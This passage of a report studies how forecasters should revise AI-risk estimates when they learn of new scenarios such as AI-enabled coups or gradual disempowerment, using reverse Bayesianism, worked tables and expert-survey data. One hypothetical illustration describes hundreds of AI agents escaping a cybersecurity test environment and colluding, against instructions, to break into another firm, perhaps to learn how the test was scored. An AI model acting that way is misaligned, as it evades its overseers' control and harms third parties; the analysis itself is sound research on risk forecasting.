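His example is a patient who assigns a probability of 50% to disease A, 25% to B and 25% to C. The doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. Suppose the patient would have split C's probability evenly between the variants. Removing C2 and rescaling the rest leaves about 57% on A, 29% on B and 14% on C1. A is still twice as probable as B, but it has gone from twice to four times as probable as C, as one would expect when the doctor has ruled out a variant that held half of C's probability.

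Piermont shows that this generalizes. If the evidence contradicts no part of either of two old entries, the ratio of their probabilities must stay the same. If it contradicts part of only one, the ratio must shift toward the other or stay the same. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the person learns only of the new possibilities. For expansions, the same conditions apply to her credences after one removes the new possibility and rescales the rest.

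Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), similarly generalized the original model so that discovering a new consequence can rule out possibilities the person used to take seriously.

The two-step account works better for published AI scenarios than for the filmgoer. Steele and Stefánsson objected that the second step has no source, but someone reading a paper on a new danger has just read pages of argument that could supply one. Piermont concedes that becoming aware can itself be informative. In one of his examples, a card player thinks his opponent is irrational until he discovers that the game has two variants. He learns nothing about the rules of either, but he now thinks it more likely that his opponent is playing sensibly by different rules.

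Because of this flexibility, Piermont's rule sometimes constrains very little. If the evidence splits every old entry, as when a person discovers a new dimension along which all her possibilities vary, the rule permits any change except raising an entry from zero.

### First example: coups and accomplices

None of these authors discusses AI risk, so the next two examples are hypothetical applications of their ideas. The forecaster starts with her original credences. She uses "takeover" to mean a takeover by AI systems and "misuse" to mean attacks such as an engineered pandemic. She then reads about AI-enabled coups and treats them as an expansion.

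Reading about coups makes her notice why her figure for misuse was so low. She had assumed that anyone planning harm on that scale would need many willing accomplices, and that some of them would refuse or talk. A coup plotter faces the same obstacle, and the scenario as she understands it works because AI replaces the accomplices. She had never considered whether AI could do that. She now calls it a toss-up in most futures, but thinks AI can replace accomplices in nine tenths of the futures with a misuse catastrophe and in all the futures with a coup. The arguments she reads then persuade her that it can.

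| Credence (%) | Before | Aware of coups | Persuaded about accomplices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 8 | 7.84 | 7.57 |
| Misuse | 2 | 1.96 | 3.41 |
| Other | 5 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| AI-enabled coup | – | 2 | 3.86 |
| No AI catastrophe | 85 | 83.30 | 80.43 |

The middle column follows reverse Bayesianism, with every old entry multiplied by 0.98. To get the last column, she multiplies each entry by the fraction of its futures in which AI can replace accomplices (0.5 for most, 0.9 for misuse, 1 for coups) and rescales the results to total 100%. Takeover goes from four times as likely as misuse to 2.2 times as likely.

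A researcher who has only the first and last columns will see a clear departure from the rule. The change also fits none of the five patterns of reductions, because an old danger has become more probable in absolute terms while takeover has become less probable. Steele and Stefánsson would not consider the change irrational. It is also consistent with extended Bayesianism, but this is weak support because the question about accomplices divides every one of her old entries, so the extended rule permits almost any change.

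Piermont's proofs supply a useful check. To apply it, one removes the new scenario, rescales the other entries to 100%, and divides each old credence by its new value. The smallest quotient is the highest probability the person could have given the evidence before accepting it. Here misuse goes from 2% to 3.54% after rescaling, and the quotient is 0.56. Her revision is therefore possible if she had given the evidence a probability of 56% or less, and she had given it about 52%. If misuse had risen to 20%, the limit would have been 10%, and it would be fair to ask her what she had learned that was so surprising.

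### Second example: well-behaved systems and gradual disempowerment

Now suppose the forecaster starts with the same figures but reads about gradual disempowerment instead. Her estimates are based on two beliefs. She thinks AI systems are 80% likely to do what their developers and users intend, and that if they do, things will almost certainly be fine. The new scenario undermines the second belief, because in it people lose their influence even though no individual system misbehaves.

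| Credence (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *Systems misbehave* | *20* | *20* |
| Takeover | 8 | 8 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |
| No AI catastrophe | 10 | 10 |
| *Systems behave* | *80* | *80* |
| Misuse | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 6 |
| Gradual disempowerment | – | 12 |
| No AI catastrophe | 75 | 60 |

Her estimate of the chance of no catastrophe if AI systems behave well falls from about 94% to 75%. In a survey that asked only for the usual entries, she would report 8% for takeover, 2% for misuse, 8% for "other", 12% for gradual disempowerment and 70% for none. Her estimate of total AI risk has doubled from 15% to 30%, and takeover has become more probable relative to "no AI catastrophe".

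Reverse Bayesianism for expansions would require her to multiply every old entry by 0.88, which would lower her credence that systems will misbehave from 20% to 17.6%. She would become more confident that AI systems will behave because she had thought of a way for well-behaved systems to end in disaster. Gradual disempowerment plays the same role here as Stonehenge does in Mahtani's coin example. The forecaster is right to hold the 20% and 80% fixed, but the usual list of scenarios does not show that split, so a tester who had only the list would give her a lower score for breaking the rule.

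One could reply that she had always counted such futures under "no AI catastrophe", which would make the new scenario a refinement. Adding its 12% back to that entry gives 82%, much nearer to the original 85%. The remaining 3 points went to "other" because finding one overlooked danger made her suspect there were more. Karni and Vierø's later model allows this, since it leaves the probability of "other" free to change.

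The extended rule handles this last change less well. "Other" rose from 5% to 8% while takeover stayed at 8%. Evidence could have caused this only by ruling out at least three eighths of her takeover futures, and nothing she read did so. Her suspicion comes only from having missed something, which is the kind of reason Steele and Stefánsson say a two-stage story cannot easily capture.

### What a tester can conclude

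When reverse Bayesianism is treated as a description of how people revise their estimates, the forecaster's reasons do not matter, however good they are. Once the tester has added the new scenario back to any old entry that already covered it, any change in the ratios larger than rounding and ordinary variation in people's estimates counts against the rule, including the changes in both examples above.

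Extended Bayesianism is harder to refute than reverse Bayesianism, and testing it requires deciding beforehand which entries the new arguments affect. A changed ratio between two entries that the arguments don't affect counts against it. So does an increase in the probability of an entry that the arguments partly rule out, relative to one they don't affect. Gaps in the record matter less, because Piermont proves that a person who follows the rule at every step will also satisfy it between her first and last estimates, as long as she never learned something she had earlier considered impossible.

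A changed ratio alone does not show that a forecaster is irrational. Everyone in this dispute requires credences to obey the laws of probability, so all would count it as an error to give coups 4% and an entry that includes them 3%. When the estimates do obey those laws, a changed ratio is evidence of a mistake only if the forecaster herself says that the new scenario has no bearing on the two old entries and that she learned nothing else relevant in between. Even then, Pettigrew would not fault her if she had stopped trusting her old estimates altogether, as the participants in the regime-change experiment seem to have done. To keep this exception from excusing every change, a tester can ask which old estimates she still stands by before asking for new ones.

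A forecaster can also be wrong to keep every ratio the same. If she accepts the argument about accomplices but still considers misuse a quarter as likely as takeover, she follows reverse Bayesianism while ignoring what she admits is a good reason to change that ratio.

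## Preparing a record of estimates for the test

So far the forecaster has written down a full list of credences twice, and little has happened in between except that she thought of a new scenario. Published estimates of AI risk rarely come in this form. A researcher may have given a chance of "doom" in a 2022 interview and a chance of human extinction by 2100 in a 2026 survey, and the two numbers may differ more because the questions differ than because the researcher's views changed. Before computing ratios, an analyst has to settle what the estimates are about, which scenarios they cover, when the forecaster became aware of the new one, and which of her old entries, if any, already covered it. The forecasters below are again hypothetical, and the calculations are original to this report unless a source is named.

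### Fix the catastrophe and the deadline

Two estimates are comparable only if they concern the same event by the same date. Some definitions of an AI catastrophe cover only human extinction, while others include any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A definition can also be wider than readers notice. If it includes every catastrophe that better decisions about AI could have prevented, it covers a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have averted.

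The choice matters a lot for gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues describe two versions of it. In the milder version, relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer while AI systems take over more and more decisions. Crime may fall and public services may improve. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. A forecaster who counts any permanent loss of control should include both versions, while one who counts only extinction should leave out the milder version and any harsher futures that people survive.

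The deadline can matter as much. In 2024, Critch gave this kind of scenario a 50% chance, placing 40 of the 50 points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050. He would presumably give about 40% for humanity ceding control by 2040, but close to zero for extinction by then.

A later deadline also raises an estimate when nothing else has changed. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2070. If the danger is the same every year, she should give about 15.5% by 2100. That rise of 5.5 points is more than adding a new 4% scenario would produce. A single correction factor does not work for a list of scenarios, because thirty extra years raise the estimate for a slow scenario more than for a sudden one. Questions about "the next twenty years" have the same problem, since their deadline moves each time someone asks them.

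If the definition or the deadline changed between two estimates, the safest course is to ask the forecaster to answer the old question again. Without a new answer, the tester should drop the pair from the test.

### Make the scenarios exclude one another

The ratios mean little if one future can fall under two entries, as can easily happen with gradual disempowerment and takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". If that event is AI systems seizing power, the future belongs under both entries.

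Suppose the forecaster with 8% on takeover, 2% on misuse and 5% on "other" adds gradual disempowerment at 4%, and half of that 4% covers futures that end in a takeover, which she already counted in her 8%. An analyst who adds up her entries gets 19%, as addition predicts, but her real total is 17% because the list counts 2 percentage points twice.

A tie-breaking rule keeps a future from being counted under two scenarios. The analyst could assign each future to the process that first made the loss irreversible, so a takeover of a society whose people had already lost all influence would count as gradual disempowerment. Classifying by the final event would work equally well, as long as both lists use the same rule. If the older list followed no rule, the analyst can merge the overlapping entries in both lists and test the ratios that remain. Entries that add up to more than 100% must overlap,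 but entries that add up to exactly 100% may overlap too, because many people adjust their last number to reach that total.

### Date the awareness

A pair of lists can test the rule only if the forecaster wrote the first before she became aware of the scenario and the second afterwards. The date the scenario was published is a poor substitute for the date she learned of it. In their January 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues thank Carl Shulman, Owen Cotton-Barratt and several others for conversations and feedback, so those people knew of the idea before it was published. David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, and Critch had already urged researchers in 2020 to study the side effects of many AI systems interacting, so a list that Krueger wrote in 2023 would probably not count as a "before" list, although it would be more than a year older than the paper.

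People may also have learned of one part of a scenario long before the rest. The paper cites a 2018 study by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered whether competition from AI could leave people unable to afford necessities. An economist who read it in 2018 would have known about the economic part of absolute disempowerment seven years before the paper came out, perhaps without ever thinking about culture or the state.

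For each person, the analyst can look for the earliest sign that they knew of the scenario, such as a citation, a talk or a forum comment. If that sign predates the person's first list, the pair of lists cannot test the rule. If it comes later, the pair is only provisionally usable, since the person may have known of the scenario for years without writing about it. Asking the person helps, though people who have known about an idea for a while are bad at remembering what it was like not to know about it.

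### Decide which old entry covered it

Suppose a forecaster's 2023 list gives 6% to sudden takeover, 6% to the scenarios in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, 3% to misuse, 5% to "other" and 80% to no AI catastrophe. In 2026 she adds gradual disempowerment at 4%. The 2023 list could have included that scenario in one of three places, or not at all.

Gradual disempowerment fits under "other" if the forecaster defined a catastrophe as any permanent loss of human control and meant "other" to include routes that nobody had described. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also supports this placement. It treats gradual disempowerment as a new class of scenario, an alternative to sudden takeover, and if the scenario was new, none of her named entries covered it. But a 2026 classification is weak evidence of what she meant in 2023.

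**Under Christiano's scenarios.** The first half of his post is also about people slowly losing control, and Kulveit and colleagues list it among the forerunners of *Gradual Disempowerment*. In Christiano's post, people lose control because AI systems pursue the wrong goals. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, society can drift away from human interests even if every AI system does what its user asks, because governments and companies have less reason to serve people once they no longer depend on their work and taxes. The forecaster's 6% therefore covered the new scenario if it was for "people slowly lose control", but not if it was for "badly trained systems slowly take control".

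A forecaster who thought of catastrophes as mass death or collapse would have counted relative disempowerment under "no AI catastrophe", since the economy grows in that scenario and no one has to die.

If she had never pictured such futures and her "other" category covered only a few vague worries about known dangers, the scenario had no place in her earlier estimates and counts as an expansion.

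In each of three possible versions of her 2026 list, gradual disempowerment gets 4% and a different entry loses 4 points. "Other" falls to 1% in the first, Christiano's scenarios fall to 2% in the second, and "no AI catastrophe" falls to 76% in the third. For each version, the analyst adds the new 4% back to the entry that supposedly used to cover it and compares the result with the 2023 list. The table gives the largest change in the log of any old entry's ratio to "no AI catastrophe". Zero means she followed reverse Bayesianism exactly.

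| Where the 2023 list had put the scenario | 4 points came from "other" | 4 points came from Christiano's scenarios | 4 points came from "no AI catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under "other" | 0 | −1.10 | +0.64 |
| Under Christiano's scenarios | −1.61 | 0 | +0.56 |
| Under "no AI catastrophe" | −1.66 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Nowhere (expansion) | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.05 |

Each version passes under one of the codings, so an analyst who chooses the coding after seeing the 2026 numbers can make the forecaster pass or fail, whatever she did. The third version also nearly passes under the last coding. Proportional rescaling would have moved "no AI catastrophe" to 76.8% and left the other old entries unchanged in whole percentages.

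The coding therefore has to come first. Two people could do it independently, seeing only the 2023 list and what the forecaster wrote about it at the time. If they disagree, the analyst should report a verdict for each coding. The coders may also decide that the scenario was split between two entries. A forecaster who counted only extinction or collapse as a catastrophe might have put the milder version, relative disempowerment, under "no AI catastrophe" and the harsher version under "other". If 3 of her 4 points are for the milder version, the analyst returns 3 points to the first entry and 1 to the second.

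The text that introduced her to the scenario also matters. The pathway in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* runs from AI displacing workers to people being unable to afford to survive, which is only the harsher version. If she learned of the scenario there, her 4% estimate would refer to a narrower scenario than if she had read *Gradual Disempowerment*.

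### Evidence that arrives in the same period

Even with the right coding, a forecaster's estimates may have changed because she learned something. Years can pass between two lists, and there is a lot of news about AI in that time.

In a hypothetical case, a forecaster writes one list before an incident and another after it. In the incident, hundreds of AI agents taking part in a company's cybersecurity test escape the test environment and, against their instructions, work together to break into another firm's systems.

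Bostrom's and Christiano's scenarios already include AI systems that evade their operators' control. A specialist would therefore treat the attack as evidence about a scenario already on her list, and any resulting change in her estimates would be ordinary learning. Someone who had never imagined AI agents acting together against instructions would become aware of the scenario and get evidence about it on the same day.

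Suppose the original forecaster reads *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025, assigns the new scenario a probability of 4%, and revises her other estimates exactly as reverse Bayesianism requires for an expansion. The attack then happens, and she considers it 1.5 times as probable in futures that lead to a takeover as in any others.

| Credence (%) | 2024 | After reading the paper | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
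| Takeover | 8 | 7.68 | 11.09 |
| Misuse | 2 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Other | 5 | 4.80 | 4.62 |
| Gradual disempowerment | – | 4 | 3.85 |
| No AI catastrophe | 85 | 81.60 | 78.58 |

A researcher who has only the 2024 and final lists would find that takeover went from four times as probable as misuse to six times as probable. The forecaster would fail the test even though she followed the rule throughout. Her total also rose by 6.4 points, which is more than the new scenario's credence, so adding that scenario cannot account for the whole increase.

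The remedy is to leave takeover out of the comparison. Misuse, "other" and "no AI catastrophe" are still in the ratio 2 to 5 to 85, and *Unforeseen Evidence* requires the ratios between entries to stay the same when the evidence does not affect them. But it is hard to tell which entries those are. A successful break-in by AI agents may also raise a forecaster's credence in misuse if she worries about criminals using such agents, and then misuse has to be left out too. The analyst also cannot easily guess how strong the evidence was for her. If investigators concluded that the agents had only been trying to learn how the test was scored, one forecaster might be reassured that the agents were not after power, while another might be alarmed that hundreds of them had cooperated.

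Evidence that bears on every danger equally is harder to spot, because it doesn't change the ratios between the dangers. Suppose a forecaster gives a new scenario 3.85%, rescales everything else in proportion, and later hears general bad news about AI that is only 5% more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if none is. Her estimates will then be 8% for takeover, 2% for misuse, 5% for "other", 4% for the new scenario and 81% for none, which is also what addition predicts. Because such a mild shift in general outlook can make one pattern look like the other, a record covering several eventful years can hardly ever separate addition from proportional rescaling for someone whose total risk estimate is this low.

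Good news can hide addition in the same way. If a forecaster goes from 15% to 19% by addition and then learns something that is a quarter less probable in the catastrophic futures than in the others, her total returns to 15%. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the new scenario's probability had come out of her residual. Her full list would correct the mistake, since "other" would have fallen only to about 4%, by the same proportion as takeover and misuse.

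The analyst can limit these problems by choosing lists written close together and noting the main events between them before looking at the second list. The analyst can also check the estimates of people who already knew the scenario. They saw the same news, so changes in their estimates show its effect without any growth in awareness.

### Wording that moves the numbers

A forecaster's answers can also change because only the second questionnaire named the new scenario. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed how large this effect can be, using a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other groups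 saw the diagram with three branches removed.

Removing a branch from the diagram does not remove the fault, so the cases it covered should have moved to "all other problems". College students who saw the full diagram put about 8% there and about 39% on the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism combined. Students who saw the diagram without those three branches should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure still rose by only half as much as it should have.

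Suppose the same people had moved from the short diagram to the full one and become aware of three new scenarios. The battery's share falls from 43% to 26%, the fuel system's from 31% to 19%, that of other engine problems from 12% to 8%, and that of "all other problems" from 14% to 8%. Each loses roughly two fifths of its share, which is close to what reverse Bayesianism predicts. But most of these people had surely heard of ignition faults already, and a consistent person who had would have taken the whole amount out of "all other problems". So if a forecaster had always counted gradual disempowerment under "other", a new questionnaire that lists it could make her look as if she had just discovered it and rescaled everything in proportion.

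The resemblance depends on which branches are missing. Another group of students saw a diagram without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They gave "all other problems" 23%, compared with 8% among students who saw the full diagram. The full diagram's figure is about two thirds lower, while its figure for the starting system is less than half lower. This looks more like a residual draw with some rescaling. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two, so splitting takeover into coups and takeovers by AI systems could raise its estimate.

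Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strongly the evidence that comes to mind speaks for it. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

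P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support theory explains the unpacking effect by proposing that naming the parts of a hypothesis usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked or makes them more vivid. In one study, students put the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

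The same effect could easily be mistaken for addition. Suppose a forecaster answers 15% when a 2022 survey asks for the chance of an AI catastrophe by any route. A 2026 survey asks about each scenario separately, and an analyst adds up her answers. If unpacking inflates them as much as it inflated the students' answers, the sum will be 15 × 73/58, or about 18.9%, even if she hasn't changed her mind about anything. If she had instead recognized a new scenario and given it 4%, addition would predict a total of 19%.

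Support theory also predicts that unpacking the alternative lowers a probability. If the support for catastrophe is 15 and the support for "no AI catastrophe" is 85, her total is 15%. If a questionnaire described several ways for AI to go well and that raised the second figure to 110, her total would drop to 12%. A survey that names both new dangers and new good outcomes could leave the total unchanged, as a residual draw would.

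Expertise reduces these effects but does not remove them. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that physicians gave less weight to possibilities that a list did not name. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew the subject better were less biased by a shortened fault tree, though they still moved too little probability to the residual category. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible causes: people may fail to think of the missing items, be unsure which branch an item belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. All three could affect AI forecasters, who often answer lists drawn up by researchers they respect.

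Another possible cause is a pull towards equal shares. People who must divide 100% among several options tend to start from an even split and adjust too little from there. In a simple model, with w as the strength of the pull and n as the number of options,

reported share = (1 − w) × real credence + w / n

Suppose a forecaster's real credence in a catastrophe stays at 15%. A survey that offers only "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe" pulls her towards 50% on each, and with w at 0.1 she reports 18.5% for catastrophe. A later survey that lists takeover, misuse, gradual disempowerment, "other" and "no AI catastrophe" pulls her towards 20% on each, so her four catastrophe estimates total 21.5%. The longer list alone causes this 3-point rise, which is about what proportional rescaling or addition would produce.

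The pull can be detected when both surveys ask for shares given a catastrophe. Going from three options to four lowers w/n by the same number of points for every old option. With w at 0.3, each old answer falls by 2.5 points, in addition to any share that moves from "other" to the newly listed scenario. Reverse Bayesianism instead predicts that the old answers fall by the same proportion, so an entry at 48% would lose three times as many points as an entry at 16%. In practice the difference is visible only when the old entries are far apart in size.

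The best protection against wording effects is to use questions that did not change. Adding the new scenario back to the entry that used to cover it does not correct for these effects, because the forecaster still answered a longer list. For total AI risk, Tversky and Koehler's findings are a reason to ask only about a catastrophe versus none. They found that people's probabilities for two complementary possibilities add up to 100%, while their separate probabilities for several parts add up to more than their probability for the whole. The excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies, such as the number of futures out of 100, and larger when the evidence was compatible with several hypotheses. An event like the hypothetical attack may therefore inflate the total for a list of separately judged dangers more than a calm year would, because it seems to fit many of them.

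When a question's wording changed, the analyst needs to estimate how much the change alone could have moved the answers. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, randomized some of its question wordings, so the analyst can estimate this effect among the researchers whose forecasts are at issue instead of relying on studies of car mechanics.

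## Applying the test to surveys of researchers

Reverse Bayesianism concerns one person's estimates before and after she recognizes a new possibility. Surveys of AI researchers mostly report group averages on a single date, and few ask about separate scenarios. Three sets of survey data are still close enough to this to check. In 2020, specialists in AI safety divided the probability of an AI catastrophe among named scenarios. Since 2016, the group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers about total AI risk. In February 2026, people invited to a meeting on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) gave a total estimate and said which dangers deserve more work. The calculations below are this report's own unless a source is cited.

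### Shares of a catastrophe in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organizations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The team published a shortened version of the results in 2021. It asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to say how probable each of five scenarios was in that case:

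- **"Superintelligence".** A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Part 2 of *What failure looks like*.** Several AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence in training, then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- **Part 1 of *What failure looks like*.** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
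- **War.** Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans that would otherwise not have been catastrophic.
- **Misuse.** Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

A sixth option covered "other scenarios". The median share for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other", because a few people gave very large shares. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more.

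These shares are conditional on a catastrophe, so they can't distinguish proportional rescaling from addition or from rescaling within AI catastrophe. More basically, the team collected them only once, so there are no earlier ratios to compare with the new ones.

### Did 69% of respondents displace "Superintelligence"?

The team did find one change. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of the "Superintelligence" scenario. Nearly all the other scenarios became prominent only in the four years or so before the survey. This does not establish that researchers made room for the newer scenarios by cutting the oldest one, which would be displacement and would break reverse Bayesianism.

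A hypothetical researcher enters the field with 12% on "Superintelligence", 8% on other AI catastrophes and 80% on no AI catastrophe. She then recognizes a new scenario and gives it 5%. The table shows how her estimate of "Superintelligence" changes under each explanation, both as a probability and as a share of all AI catastrophes.

| | Probability of "Superintelligence" (%) | Its share of AI catastrophes (%) |
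|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 60 |
| Proportional rescaling | 11.4 | 47.5 |
| Addition | 12 | 48 |
| Residual draw | 12 | 60 |
| Displacement | 7 | 35 |
| Rescaling within AI catastrophe | 9 | 45 |

If a respondent was thinking of shares when she answered, four of the five explanations would lead her to say she had lowered her estimate, including proportional rescaling, which reverse Bayesianism requires for an expansion. Respondents probably were thinking of shares, since the rest of the questionnaire was about them. The survey team similarly suggested that people may have come to think other scenarios were more likely to happen first, without finding the premises of "Superintelligence" any less plausible.

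If she was thinking of plain probabilities, the 69% would be more informative. Addition would not have changed her estimate, and proportional rescaling would have changed it by only 0.6 points, which she might not remember years later. The large share of people reporting a cut would then suggest displacement, rescaling within AI catastrophe, or learning. Learning is plausible because several writers published criticisms of the original arguments for the scenario in those same years. A researcher persuaded by them would have lowered her estimate even if nobody had proposed an alternative.

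The way people enter the field could also produce a drop. Someone who took up AI safety because *Superintelligence* alarmed her probably started when her estimate for its best-known scenario was unusually high. Her estimate was then more likely to fall than to rise, whether or not she heard of another danger.

Respondents also answered from memory, comparing their current estimate with an earlier one they might never have written down. The year of that earlier estimate varied from person to person. A researcher who joined in 2015 had probably not heard of most of the other scenarios, while one who joined in early 2020 could have read about all five in her first month. The second researcher's awareness may not have grown at all since she joined, but both count the same way in the 69% figure.

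Even if respondents remembered perfectly, their answers would not be enough for the test, because the published question covers only one scenario and a ratio requires two. The 69% is therefore compatible with displacement but almost no evidence for it. It is slight evidence against the idea that most researchers took the probability of the newer scenarios entirely from their residual, since that would have left both the probability and the share of "Superintelligence" unchanged.

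### Averages close to one-sixth

An equal split across six options would give each 16.7%. The means for the five named scenarios are all within two percentage points of that, and only "other", at 25%, is well above it. Respondents who had no real opinion and split 100% evenly could produce averages like these, and the pull towards equal shares could also have contributed.

But even splitting can't be the whole explanation, because it would give each of the six options about 17%, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. In the simple model from the previous section, a person with a pull of strength w never reports less than w/6, so w was at most 0.3 for the 77% of respondents who gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Answers also varied between respondents, with an average distance from the mean of 9 to 18 points, depending on the scenario. That distance would have been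 zero if everybody had split evenly, and about 28 points if the respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

Both of those extreme groups would produce means of 16.7%, so the means tell us very little about how any individual weighed the scenarios. When a survey has two rounds, testing the means can even give the wrong answer. Suppose one researcher gives shares of 60% to takeover, 20% to misuse and 20% to "other", and another gives 20%, 60% and 20%. Both then hear of a new scenario. The first gives it 10%, the second gives it 50%, and each shrinks the old shares in proportion.

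| Share given a catastrophe (%) | First researcher, before | First researcher, after | Second researcher, before | Second researcher, after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 60 | 54 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 32 |
| Misuse | 20 | 18 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 24 |
| Other | 20 | 18 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| New scenario | – | 10 | – | 50 | – | 30 |

Neither researcher changed a ratio between old entries, but in the means, takeover went from as probable as misuse to a third more probable. An analyst who had only the means would wrongly conclude that the researchers had violated reverse Bayesianism. Medians have the same problem, and they also need not add up to 100%. In the 2020 survey, the six medians add up to no more than about 80%.

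Missing answers also complicate the means. The team asked people not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This sensible precaution helps show when respondents were aware of a scenario, since anyone who followed the instruction and gave an estimate had already considered it. But it also means that the averages for two scenarios may come from different sets of people.

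### What "other" contained

The 2020 survey is more useful as evidence about the residual. After reading five named scenarios, the median specialist still assigned a fifth of the probability of an AI catastrophe to other scenarios. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

For those people, "other" covered both dangers they had yet to imagine and specific dangers they had imagined but nobody had published. When a paper later described one of the unpublished dangers, a respondent who had already imagined it could have moved its probability from "other" to a new entry. That would be a residual draw, but it would not show how she handles awareness growth, because her awareness didn't grow.

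The "other" category also contains little probability to draw on. A researcher who puts total AI risk at 10% and assigns 20% of that to "other" has only 2 percentage points in the category, so if she gave gradual disempowerment 5%, at least 3 points came from outside it.

The scenario descriptions would help anyone who wanted to survey the same people again. "Misuse" covers deliberate misuse by one or more actors, so an analyst should treat coups as a refinement of that entry. Gradual disempowerment belongs partly under Part 1 of *What failure looks like*, as the team described it, and partly under "other". The team tried to keep the scenarios separate, for instance by excluding from Part 1 any future in which "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurs, but later acknowledged that they were still not fully exclusive.

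### AI Impacts' question about total risk

AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI venues four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Almost all of the 2023 questions match the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The group published the December 2024 results in September 2026.

The survey's main question on extreme risk asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. This is close to total AI risk as defined here, since it covers every route to those outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 respondents in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, gives a median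 of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for December 2024.

Not every respondent saw that wording, because AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. One version added a time limit of a hundred years. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between their answers, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes this as a way of checking that people's views hold up when the question changes. It adds that a median of 5% for the next hundred years implies at least 5% for all time.

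In 2023 every version of the question had a median of either 5% or 10%. Wording alone could therefore move the median by five percentage points within one survey, which is as much as the median for the main wording rose between 2023 and December 2024. Any comparison between rounds has to use the same wording.

Other questions in the series show how much the description of an event can change these researchers' answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The two events seem nearly the same, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

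Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists. One possibility they raise is that the people asked about occupations had first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through these examples shifted their overall view. If so, listing scenarios before asking for total AI risk could also shift the total, much as the unpacking effect would.

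### How little a flat median excludes

The median stayed near 5% for most of the series, but this is weak evidence against proportional rescaling or addition, because rounding could hide the increase that either predicts when researchers recognize new scenarios. A respondent at 5% who recognizes a new scenario and gives it 2% moves only to 6.9% under proportional rescaling and to 7% under addition. People usually give round numbers when asked for such an estimate, so she would probably still answer 5%.

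| Credence in the new scenario (%) | Total under proportional rescaling (%) | Total under addition (%) | Nearer to 5% or 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.90 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.85 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 9.75 | 10 | 10 |

A respondent who rounds to the nearer of 5% and 10% would switch to 10% only if they gave the new scenario more than about 2.6% under proportional rescaling, or 2.5% under addition. A median that stays at 5% therefore rules out only that the typical respondent added a fairly large new danger to an unchanged list of old ones.

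The test might have worked better for the period from 2016 to 2022. Of the four scenarios dated earlier in this report, only Christiano's *What failure looks like*, from March 2019, appeared between two of the surveys. Over that period, the date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved by just one year, from 2061 to 2060, so there was apparently little general change in outlook on the speed of AI progress to confuse the comparison. But the respondents were authors of technical papers, and their answers don't show how many had read Christiano's post. If most had not, their awareness did not grow and they had no reason to change their estimates.

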